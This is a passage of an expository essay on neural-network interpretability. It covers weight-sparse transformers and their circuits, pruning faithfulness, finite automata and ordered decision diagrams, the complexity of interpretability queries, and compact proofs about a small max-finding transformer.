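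The result is valid, but its premise assumes that a shorter description is easier to understand, which is the point in question. The premise is also stronger than the conclusion needs, because the total would still fall if interpretation became slightly harder and the representation much shorter.

Ordinary codes do not satisfy the premise. In the code used earlier for Antihydra, every six-state Turing machine takes 56 bits, so the premise would require all of them to be equally hard to interpret. But a six-state machine that halts on its first step is easier to interpret than Antihydra. A comonotonic code would have to give more readable machines shorter codewords, so its designer would first have to know which machines are more readable.

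Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that none of their formal results assume that explanatory optimism holds, and that the code in their worked example is not comonotonic. They add that if the components have no simpler interpretation, compression with a comonotonic code will fail, which exposes the problem. An ordinary code gives no such warning, because compression can succeed even as the result becomes harder to read.

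Their proposal is still useful for designing codes. Researchers can give shorter codewords to models with properties they expect to help readers, such as sparse connections, few dimensions or a hierarchy. They can then test whether people find such models easier to understand, for example by training networks in which most weights are zero.

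## Weight-sparse transformers, where each part has few connections

When most of a network's weights are zero, a reader has far fewer connections to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such language models at OpenAI. Their constraint limits how many connections each part has, rather than the length of the whole description.

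### Training with most weights at zero

For each token, a transformer carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer. Each place in the list is called a residual channel. Every layer reads from these channels and adds its results back to them. In an ordinary dense transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every channel.

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with eight layers and 2,048 channels, on Python code. Each training step adjusts the weights as usual, then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also set about three-quarters of their neuron values to zero at each token.

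Gao's note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains why weight sparsity matters more than activation sparsity for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder makes only a few features active at a time, but each feature may still interact with thousands of others. If most weights are zero, most parts are not directly connected to each other.

Limiting how many neurons are active can still make single neurons clearer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) allowed only eight active neurons per layer. Short descriptions of these neurons predicted when they would be active with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss (average prediction error).

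### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. After `while True`, for example, the model should choose a colon, and after `return True`, a new line. They then looked for the smallest circuit in the network that could do each task.

They counted a circuit's nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

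To find the circuit, the researchers gave every node a switch. Switching a node off fixes its value at its average over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input. An optimiser then searched for switch settings that kept both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. The target loss was 0.15, which a model would reach by always giving the right continuation a probability of 86 percent.

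A circuit that reaches the target with everything else switched off is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also switched off only the circuit's nodes, and the model then did the task very badly, which shows that the circuit is necessary. Both tests are useful because the whole network is always sufficient, and a part that every task depends on is always necessary.

They used the same method to prune a dense model whose loss on ordinary code was similar to the sparse model's. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's.

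### The circuit that closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The published circuit for choosing the right closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. One residual channel marks an opening double quote, and another marks an opening single quote.
2. A neuron in the first layer gives a positive value for either mark. It detects quotes.
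3. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one. It records the type.
4. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.
5. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The fourth step uses an attention head, which computes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Each token's weight depends on the product of two numbers, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one. Here the query is nearly constant, and the key comes from the quote detector. Suppose the product is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at twenty other tokens. The weights are proportional to e⁸ and e⁰, so the quote gets about 2,981/3,001 of the total weight, or more than 99 percent. The average is then almost exactly the quote's type.

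The totals fit this account if both neurons read both of the original channels. That gives four edges into the neurons, two out of them, one into the key, one into the value, and one out of the head. The nodes are the two neurons, the query, key and value, four reads, and three writes.

A reader can explain what each step does and what each part is for, and can predict what the circuit will do with a new string. The parts also have few other connections to check. The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. A single neuron in a dense model of the usual width has 4,096 edges. Some nodes keep exactly the same meaning in all kinds of code, but others respond to different things outside this task.

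### Predicting a model's mistakes

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is above a threshold.

Using an average makes the circuit unreliable. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit closes both correctly. But a nested list of forty tokens averages only 0.05, so the circuit closes it with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list could raise the average to 0.2 and make the circuit close the list with two brackets instead of one.

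Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and found them in the unpruned model. They could also fool dense models of similar ability this way. These results are better evidence of understanding than a small edge count, because nobody had used the predicted behaviour to find the circuit.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other attention channels and neurons that have another 1,217 edges. They think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, has seven attention channels with 100 edges. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers had chosen them because they looked simple.

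### Why sparse does not mean short

A description of a sparse network has to state where the nonzero weights are as well as how large they are. For N possible weights, of which k are nonzero and take b bits each, the length is

k × b + log₂(number of ways to choose k positions out of N)

When k is a small share of N, this is about k × (b + log₂(N/k) + 1.44). At one weight in 1,000, each position takes about 11.4 bits, so a 16-bit weight takes 27.4 bits altogether. The table gives the lengths for networks with a million nonzero weights:

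| Possible weights | Bits for values | Bits for positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (dense) | 16 million | 0 | 16 million |
| 10 million | 16 million | 4.7 million | 20.7 million |
| 1 billion | 16 million | 11.4 million | 27.4 million |

Layers in the third row are about ten times as wide as those in the second, so the average neuron has a tenth as many connections, but the description is a third longer. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. A limit on the total length of the description would instead favor narrower models.

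The figures for real models are similar. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. One sparse model had 1.3 million nonzero weights, or one in 200 of its weights, and the dense model had 1.4 million. At 16 bits per weight, the sparse model takes about 32.6 million bits to describe, including the bits that record which weights are nonzero, and the dense model takes 22.4 million.

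A dense network can have a very short description. If a random number generator produces all its weights from a 256-bit seed, the seed and a small program describe the network completely, but every neuron still connects to every channel.

Gao and colleagues even added a large dense table to make their models easier to read. It adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. With 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, or 67 million bits at 16 bits each. This is longer than any description in the table above, but the dense table is easy to use because each entry concerns only one pair of tokens. It also means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow which.

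### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights, including zeros, stays fixed, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability.

Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so they can't make full use of those units. The researchers believe that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not match the speed of chips built for solid blocks, because it would need space for wiring that can send any weight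 to any place.

The researchers have also been unable to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way, and hope instead to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

### Can single weights be explained?

The circuits cover only 20 tasks, so they leave most of the weights unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tested weights without choosing a task first, looking for a short rule that describes when each one matters.

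They set the weight to zero and noted the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions. One such rule is that a weight matters when the current word is `import` or `from`.

Two checks then test each rule. Let E be the loss of the normal model, E₀ the loss without the weight, and E_f the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. The first check is

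recovery = 1 − (E_f − E) / (E₀ − E)

The second, called inverse, is calculated with the same formula, but the weight is kept only where the rule does *not* apply. A good rule has high recovery and low inverse. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.00005, recovery is 87.5 percent. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00038, inverse is 5 percent. This rule passes because recovery is at least 75 percent and inverse is at most 25 percent. A rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that always applied would pass.

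Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tried the best rule for each weight on new text. The last column counts only weights whose rules held up reliably across ten more pieces of text:

| Model | Passed on original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
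| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Drori models, because they were trained on the same stories. The four models ranked in the same order with other pass marks, with between 1 and 150 candidate rules, and with four different language models writing the rules. The percentages are less reliable, since changing the language model moved them by up to 30 percentage points.

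These figures cover only nonzero weights. Even in the best model, 85 percent of these weights have no reliable rule. Some may have a simple role that the rules could not express, because the rules rarely used tokens more than two or three positions away. A rule such as "inside an open string" would need to depend on more text.

In one successful example, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules link some of these weights to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the network computes with it.

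### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Because sparse models take so much compute, researchers would like to use them to explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a pair of translators, called bridges, before each attention or neuron step. One translator turns the dense model's values into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training penalises translation errors and any change in the dense model's final predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

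For a string that opened with a double quote, the researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote. They translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was weaker. These results suggest that the two models hold some of the same information in corresponding places, but not that they process it in the same way.

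Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, took a more direct route in August 2026. They replaced each weight matrix W of an existing dense model with a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some channels and writes to others. The removable subcomponents of parameter decomposition have a similar form, but their lists of numbers need not contain any zeros.

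They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.77 million nonzero weights. The errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the values of the nonzero weights, but not their positions, reduced the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text and the sparse training used 2.884 billion, although the decomposition also benefited from everything GPT-2 had already learned.

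To check that the zeros made the circuits smaller, Yan and colleagues also split one matrix into dense factors in two standard ways. Both splits were exact, but the resulting circuits needed more edges to do the same tasks.

"Few connections" could still mean more than a thousand per unit here. In Yan and colleagues' main test on a single matrix, the two factors together have about 1.2 million nonzero weights, half as many as the original. With about 770 units, roughly the number per matrix in one of their GPT-2 experiments, that would be around 1,500 connections per unit. They also found that units interact through the neurons that follow them, and warn against treating each unit as independent.

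### Does pruning make circuits look better than they are?

Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found that pruning can produce a circuit the original model does not use. In one test, the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when", a nonsensical pattern that a model would not learn from stories. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

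Pruning is a kind of training, because the choice of which nodes to keep can store information. Specifying 30 nodes out of 10,000, for example, takes about 290 bits. The task used only ten names, each with one of two answers, so ten bits are enough to store all the answers.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits must have used a different method from the model's.

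Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero rather than to their average because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but they would have required about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. Drori concluded that the fault lies in the pruning and is little evidence about sparse training itself.

Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness, in which any discarded node may take any value it normally has. But they argued that replacing values with averages should usually harm a circuit, so it is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, and they cited the test of necessity as a further safeguard. The nonsense task is evidence against the first argument, though that experiment replaced values with zeros instead of averages and used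 much smaller models. Circuits can also fail the necessity test. When Yan and colleagues removed the circuits they had found in their own sparse-trained model, performance on two of four tasks hardly fell or even improved. That model was much less sparse than OpenAI's, with about a third of its weights nonzero.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested letting an opponent choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, as in the removal test from parameter decomposition.

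The bracket circuit is less open to this objection, because its predictions came true in the unpruned model.

### Many parts with few connections each

Choosing a closing quote is a very simple task, and its circuit uses only two neurons and two attention channels. Commenting on Leo Gao's 2025 post about the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would cope with larger circuits, such as the ones behind a model's goals, which presumably have far more parts. The researchers acknowledge in their announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that "large parts" of the models' computation "remain uninterpreted", and the paper says that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even if all went well.

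They propose two ways forward. One is to have other AI systems do the reading, using sparse circuits as a simpler language. The other is to explain less, by training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important topic, such as deception. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Limiting each part's connections does not ensure that the whole network is readable. If each part reads from 20 others, it can depend on as many as 8,000 parts three steps back. Boolean circuits are sparser than any of these networks, with at most two inputs per gate, yet they can compute anything a computer can, including the hash function that hides a password. To make questions about the whole answerable, a constraint must also limit how the parts combine.

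## Decision diagrams and finite automata, where the smallest form can be queried

A finite automaton reads its input once, one symbol at a time, and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A table gives the next state for every state and symbol, and the automaton accepts the input if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Antihydra has only six states, but it also has an endless tape to write on. Many questions that no general method can decide for Turing machines can be answered quickly for finite automata, which have no such tape. Every finite automaton also has a single smallest equivalent, in which each state has a definite meaning.

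### One state for each kind of past

The following automaton accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the number of 1s is a multiple of three. It starts in state A, which is also the only accepting state:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | B | C |
| C | C | A |

The strings 1 and 10111 both lead to state B. They contain one and four 1s, which leave the same remainder when divided by three, so if the same symbols are added to each, the automaton accepts both or rejects both. The string 11 leads to state C. Strings 11 and 10111 need different states because adding a 1 to each gives 111, which the automaton accepts, and 101111, which it rejects.

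John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem in 1957. Call two pasts equivalent if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict after both. The smallest automaton then has exactly one state for each class of equivalent pasts. The proof has three steps:

- Two pasts that lead to the same state are equivalent, because the automaton does the same thing from there on. Pasts from different classes therefore need different states, so no automaton can have fewer states than there are classes.
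- The classes themselves can serve as states. Equivalent pasts remain equivalent after the same extra symbol, so the class and the symbol together determine the next class.
- In any other automaton with this many states, each state matches exactly one class. It can differ from the first one only in the names of its states.

If there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton can recognize the language. For example, no finite automaton can check whether a string has as many 0s as 1s, because each possible surplus of 0s forms a separate class.

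For Boolean circuits, choosing the alphabetically first of the smallest circuits gave a canonical form, but the choice was arbitrary and the circuit was hard to find. The smallest automaton requires no such choice and is easy to find. The algorithm removes every state that no input can reach, then divides the remaining states into two groups, accepting and non-accepting. Whenever some symbol takes two states in the same group to different groups, the algorithm separates them. When no group can be split further, it merges each group into one state.

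### Checking every card number at once

A finite automaton can perform the Luhn check for card numbers if it reads the digits from right to left. It has to track the last digit of the running total and whether to double the next digit. That makes 10 × 2 = 20 states, none of which can be merged.

A computer can use this automaton to find out whether a number with one wrong digit can pass the check. It tracks two copies of the automaton, one reading a valid number and the other reading the same number with one digit changed. Each situation is defined by the states of the two copies and whether the wrong digit has appeared yet, so there are at most 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 situations. Starting from the initial situation, the computer marks every situation that some choice of digits can lead to. No marked situation has both copies accepting after the error, so the check catches every single-digit error.

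The search covers numbers of every length in a fraction of a second, and running it doesn't require understanding why doubling works. A similar search for swaps of neighbouring digits would find the exception, 0 and 9.

### Ordered decision diagrams

A decision diagram does something similar for functions with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs. It is a flowchart in which each node tests one input and has one arrow for yes and one for no, and every path ends at a 0 or 1. Paths that split can meet again, unlike the branches of a tree.

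Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, required every path through a decision diagram to test the inputs in the same order. He called a diagram reduced if it cannot be made smaller by removing a node whose two branches lead to the same place, or by merging two nodes that test the same input and whose corresponding branches lead to the same places.

With the inputs in the order badge, code, guard, the lock on the laboratory door has this reduced diagram:

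| Node | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a badge? | 0 (stay shut) | go to node 2 |
| 2 | Is there a code? | go to node 3 | 1 (open) |
| 3 | Has a guard approved? | 0 (stay shut) | 1 (open) |

Both engineers' circuits reduce to this diagram. Bryant proved that, for a fixed order, every function has exactly one reduced diagram, and that it is the smallest. The proof works upwards from functions of fewer inputs. Setting the first input that affects the result to "no" or "yes" leaves two different functions of the remaining inputs, each of which already has a unique reduced diagram. The top node has to test this input, since testing an earlier one would make no difference, and its arrows have to lead to those two diagrams, so the whole diagram is determined. As in the smallest automaton, each node stands for all the partial inputs that leave the same function to work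 out.

The reduced diagram answers several questions quickly:

- *Does the function ever give 1?* It does unless the whole diagram is a single 0. To find an input that gives 1, follow the arrows from the top and avoid the final 0. In a reduced diagram every question can still lead to a 1, so this takes at most one step per input.
- *Do two functions always agree?* They do exactly when their diagrams match node for node.
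- *How many inputs give 1?* Work upwards from the bottom. At node 3, half of the cases open the door. At node 2, half open it at once and half of the rest open it later, which makes three-quarters. At node 1, only the half with a badge get any further, so the door opens in three-eighths of all cases, or three of the eight combinations.

Nobody knows a fast method for answering any of these questions about circuits in general. Answering them with a diagram requires first converting the circuit into one, which can itself take a lot of work. Bryant's method builds the diagram gate by gate, and combining two diagrams takes time roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. This works very well if the diagrams stay small, but soon becomes impossible if they grow at each gate.

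In Bryant's tests on arithmetic logic units, the parts of a processor that add, subtract and compare numbers, the diagrams stayed small. The 64-bit version has 927 gates and 134 inputs, and its largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. The inputs allow about 2.2 × 10^40 combinations, and a computer running a million instructions per second took 96 minutes to prove that the circuit matched its specification for all of them.

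### A perfect obfuscator that hides only the author's route

Reducing a diagram also obfuscates it perfectly. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that reduction meets their best-possible standard, under which a reader can learn nothing from the result that they couldn't also learn from any other diagram for the same function. An efficient simulator can reduce whatever diagram it has and get the identical result, unlike with the smallest circuit. The guarantee holds even against a reader with unlimited time.

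The obfuscator hides how the author computed the function. Suppose one programmer writes the Luhn check by subtracting nine from any doubled digit above nine, and another adds the two digits of the doubled number, so that 14 becomes 1 + 4 = 5. Both programs have the same 20-state automaton, so nobody can tell from it which method the author used.

The diagram still fully reveals the function's behaviour. For a password checker with a 128-bit password, the diagram is a chain of 128 questions, and a wrong answer to any of them leads straight to 0. Anyone can read off the password by following the right answers. Goldwasser and Rothblum used this example to show that no obfuscator that produces ordered diagrams can be a virtual black box for every ordered diagram. They left open whether an obfuscator that produces a more powerful kind of circuit could hide what every such diagram does.

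So hiding a program's origin and hiding its behaviour are separate achievements.

The restriction helps only if the author has to supply the diagram. A reader who has only a hash of the password can't draw the chain of 128 questions without first finding the password. For the program that accepts inputs whose hash begins with 100 zero bits, anyone who supplied a diagram of manageable size would also reveal an accepted input, because a reader could find one by following the diagram for at most 128 steps.

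### What the restriction costs

The size of a diagram can depend enormously on the order of the inputs. Bryant's example is a function of n pairs of inputs that gives 1 if both members of some pair are 1:

x₁y₁ ∨ x₂y₂ ∨ … ∨ xₙyₙ

If the order keeps each pair together, the diagram needs 2n + 2 nodes, one for each input and two for the outputs 0 and 1. It only has to track the current pair, because an earlier pair of 1s would already have made the output 1. If all the x's come first, each of their 2ⁿ combinations leaves a different function of the y's, so no two paths can merge before the y's are read, and the diagram needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes. For 20 pairs, that is 42 nodes in the first order and 2,097,152 in the second.

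Finding the best order is a hard problem. Bryant reported that people who understand a circuit can usually choose a good order. For adding two numbers, a good order alternates between their digits, starting with the lowest, as a person does when adding on paper.

Automata have a similar problem. To check whether the nth symbol from the end is a 1, an automaton has to keep the last n symbols, because the input could end at any point. If two sequences of n symbols differ, adding enough further symbols to both moves a difference to the nth place from the end. Each of the 2ⁿ sequences therefore needs its own state, so the smallest automaton has 2ⁿ states, or 1,048,576 for n = 20. An automaton that reads the string backwards needs only 22 states.

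A nondeterministic automaton can accept the same strings with n + 1 states while reading forwards. It may have several possible moves for the same symbol, and it accepts if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. It can stay in its start state as it reads, and at any 1 it may start counting the n − 1 symbols that should follow. For n = 20 this reduces a million states to 21, but much of what made automata readable is lost. A function can have several different smallest nondeterministic automata. Finding one of them, or deciding whether two nondeterministic automata accept the same strings, is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder.

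No order of the inputs keeps the diagram for multiplication small. Bryant proved this for two n-digit binary numbers by taking one of them to be a power of two, so that multiplying by it only shifts the digits of the other. For any order, some digit of the product has a diagram that reads at least n/8 digits of one number before the digits that determine the shift. That diagram must distinguish every combination of values of those early digits, which takes at least 2^(n/8) nodes.

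For 64-bit numbers that is only 256 nodes, but the true figure is far higher. Woelfel (2000), in *New Bounds on the OBDD-Size of Integer Multiplication via Universal Hashing*, proved that the middle digit of the product alone needs at least 2^(n/2)/96 nodes, or about 45 million for 64-bit numbers. The lecture notes *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* give a count of 40,563,945 nodes for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, and the count grows by a factor of 2.86 with each extra bit. At that rate, 20 bits would take 2.7 billion nodes. According to Beame and Liew, similar limits apply to much more general kinds of diagram.

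Yet children learn to multiply at school, and a circuit that uses the school method for 64-bit numbers needs only about 25,000 gates in a very regular pattern. So the restricted language cannot practically represent a computation that is both short and easy to explain.

### Which models answer which questions quickly

People often say that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tested this by comparing how hard it is to compute answers to the same queries about each. Their decision diagrams were slightly more general than Bryant's because the order of the questions could differ from path to path, though no question could appear twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case of these diagrams.

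They considered four questions about a model with yes-or-no inputs:

- *Smallest change.* How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? Someone at the laboratory door with no badge, no code and no approval needs two changes.
- *Checking a reason.* Do certain inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? Not having a badge does.
- *Shortest reason.* What is the smallest set of inputs that settles this decision?
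- *Counting.* With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others give a "yes"?

The table shows their results. "Fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Shortest reason | NP-complete | fast | harder still |
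| Counting | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and coNP-complete problems are the same problems with the yes and no answers swapped, such as deciding whether a formula is never true. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are probably harder than either, in the sense that they would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any problem in NP instantly.

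Questions about neural networks are so hard to answer because networks can simulate any Boolean circuit. ReLU(1 − x) works as a NOT gate, and ReLU(x + y − 1) works as an AND gate. Any question that is hard to answer about circuits is therefore at least as hard to answer about networks.

Decision trees and linear models each make some questions hard to answer. The path that a case takes through a tree is always a reason for the decision, but finding the shortest reason is NP-complete. In a linear model, each input raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount, so the shortest reason consists of the inputs that move the total furthest towards the decision. But counting the input combinations that bring the total above a threshold is hard if the weights are long numbers. The count is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, and a fast method can always approximate it well. Under the usual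 assumptions, neither small weights nor approximation solves the problem for neural networks.

Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. Finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a certain hierarchy of problem classes doesn't collapse and the weights aren't too long.

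The ranking can change when the question concerns the whole model rather than one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compared finding the inputs that determine a single decision with finding a set that determines every decision. The second problem is easier for neural networks and decision trees but harder for linear models. It is trivial for a reduced decision diagram, because the diagram tests only inputs that can affect the result.

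Combining models changes the results. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that a computer can quickly find several types of explanation for a group of decision trees if there are only a few trees, but that the same doesn't hold for groups of linear models. Three trees with 100 end points each have a million combinations of end points, which a computer can go through, but a hundred such trees have 10^200, which is too many.

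### The search for network circuits

Similar results apply to finding a network circuit, the part of a neural network that produces one behaviour. As with Boolean circuits, a fast method for finding the smallest one that matches the full network's output on every input would also solve satisfiability. When a network encodes a logical formula, its smallest network circuit is empty exactly when the formula is always false.

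In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue that understanding neural circuits would remain hard even without any practical obstacles, and prove that approximation does not remove the difficulty in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse many versions of the search for circuits in artificial networks and find that most of the ambitious ones are intractable.

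Researchers don't have to look for the smallest possible circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines four grades of "minimal", from quasi-minimal to the smallest possible. The differences matter because a circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any single part would break it. For example, two parts whose effects cancel out can be removed only together.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular network is hard to understand. The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse models, for example, were small enough for people to follow. But the researchers used an optimiser and a sample of inputs to find them, which doesn't guarantee that the circuits were the smallest or would work for every input.

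### Why the language also needs a size limit

"Fast" in these results means fast for a computer, relative to the model's size. A decision diagram with 40 million nodes counts as easy to query, although a person who spent one second on each node would need more than fifteen months without a break to read them all. Barceló and colleagues acknowledged that their rankings depend on the choice of questions, and didn't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

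*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) uses a measure of complexity closer to a human reader's situation. It counts the nodes in a decision tree, with the aim of reflecting how a person walks through the decisions. For a group of trees it counts the nodes in all of them, and for a neural network it counts the connections.

Even a diagram with a few thousand nodes can be too large for a person to understand. Bryant found that the diagram for each output of an 8-bit multiplier needs no more than 5,000 nodes. A computer can use such a diagram to answer any of the quick questions almost at once, but someone who studied it node by node would probably never notice that it multiplies. Each node represents an exact function, the one left to compute from that point, but most of these functions have no name a person would know.

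Limiting the number of nodes in a decision diagram also limits the length of its description in a restricted language. In a diagram with 1,000 nodes and 64 inputs, each node takes about 26 bits (6 to identify the input it tests and 10 for each of its two arrows), so the whole diagram takes about 26,000 bits. The restricted language makes questions about the whole function quick to answer, and the limit on nodes keeps the diagram small enough for a person to go through.

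Counting nodes can overstate how hard it is to understand a diagram with a regular pattern. The sizes Bryant reported for the largest diagram in each arithmetic unit, from 4 bits to 64, all equal 45 nodes per bit plus 17. This suggests that the diagram repeats one block of 45 nodes, and that a reader who understood the block would understand most of the rest. A limit of 1,000 nodes would allow the 16-bit version and exclude the 64-bit one, which is probably not much harder to understand.

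## Short proofs about a small transformer

No fast method answers questions about every neural network, but a particular network may have enough structure for someone to prove a fact about it quickly. A constraint could therefore require each small model to come with a short proof of what it does, without changing the language. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote such proofs for small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. They mainly wanted to use proofs to measure how well people understand a network.

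### What counts as a proof

In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. The network has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network M of this design,

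C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

If C returns 0.95 for a network, that network is right on at least 95 percent of lists. The argument is short compared with the program's run, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof of nothing. At the other extreme, C can run the network on every list and return the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimated that this takes 2⁴⁷ operations. (That looks too high. One run of this network needs roughly 70,000 operations, which makes about 2⁴⁰ for all the lists.)

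### How the network finds the largest number

To find something in between, they first worked out how one of the networks does its task. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.44, whatever the last number in the list is. In the list 12, 50, 48, 20, the 50 gets 3.44², or about 11.8, times as much weight as the 48, and the other two get almost none, so the 50 has about 92 percent of the total. The network then copies whatever it attends to into its answer.

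Two other influences are small: the position of each number in the list and a direct path from the last number to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

### From 17 million lists to 179,000 cases

The first shorter proof is "cubic", because its cost grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are. It saves work in three ways:

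- *Simpler lists are enough.* In the list 12, 50, 30, 20, the 12 and the 30 are neither the largest number nor the last. Change the 30 to 12, or the 12 to 30. Leaving position aside, the score of any wrong answer relative to the right one lies between its values for these two simpler lists. So if the network gets both of them right, it gets the original right too. This relies on the design of the network, because attention is a weighted average.
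- *The order hardly matters.* The program assumes the worst possible order for each list. This costs little accuracy, because training left the position weights with very little influence.
- *The contributions add up.* With only one layer, the program can work out five tables of contributions once and look up the entries for each case. This also relies on the design.

The remaining step is to check each of the 178,816 combinations of largest number, last number, one other number and how often that other number appears.

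The program then counts the lists that these checks cover. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are below 50. If 45 of the 50 smaller numbers pass the check, the proof covers every list whose other two numbers are among those 45. The 50 can be in any of the first three places, so the proof covers 3 × 45² = 6,075 of the 7,500 lists. The program counts the rest as failures, even though the network may get many of them right.

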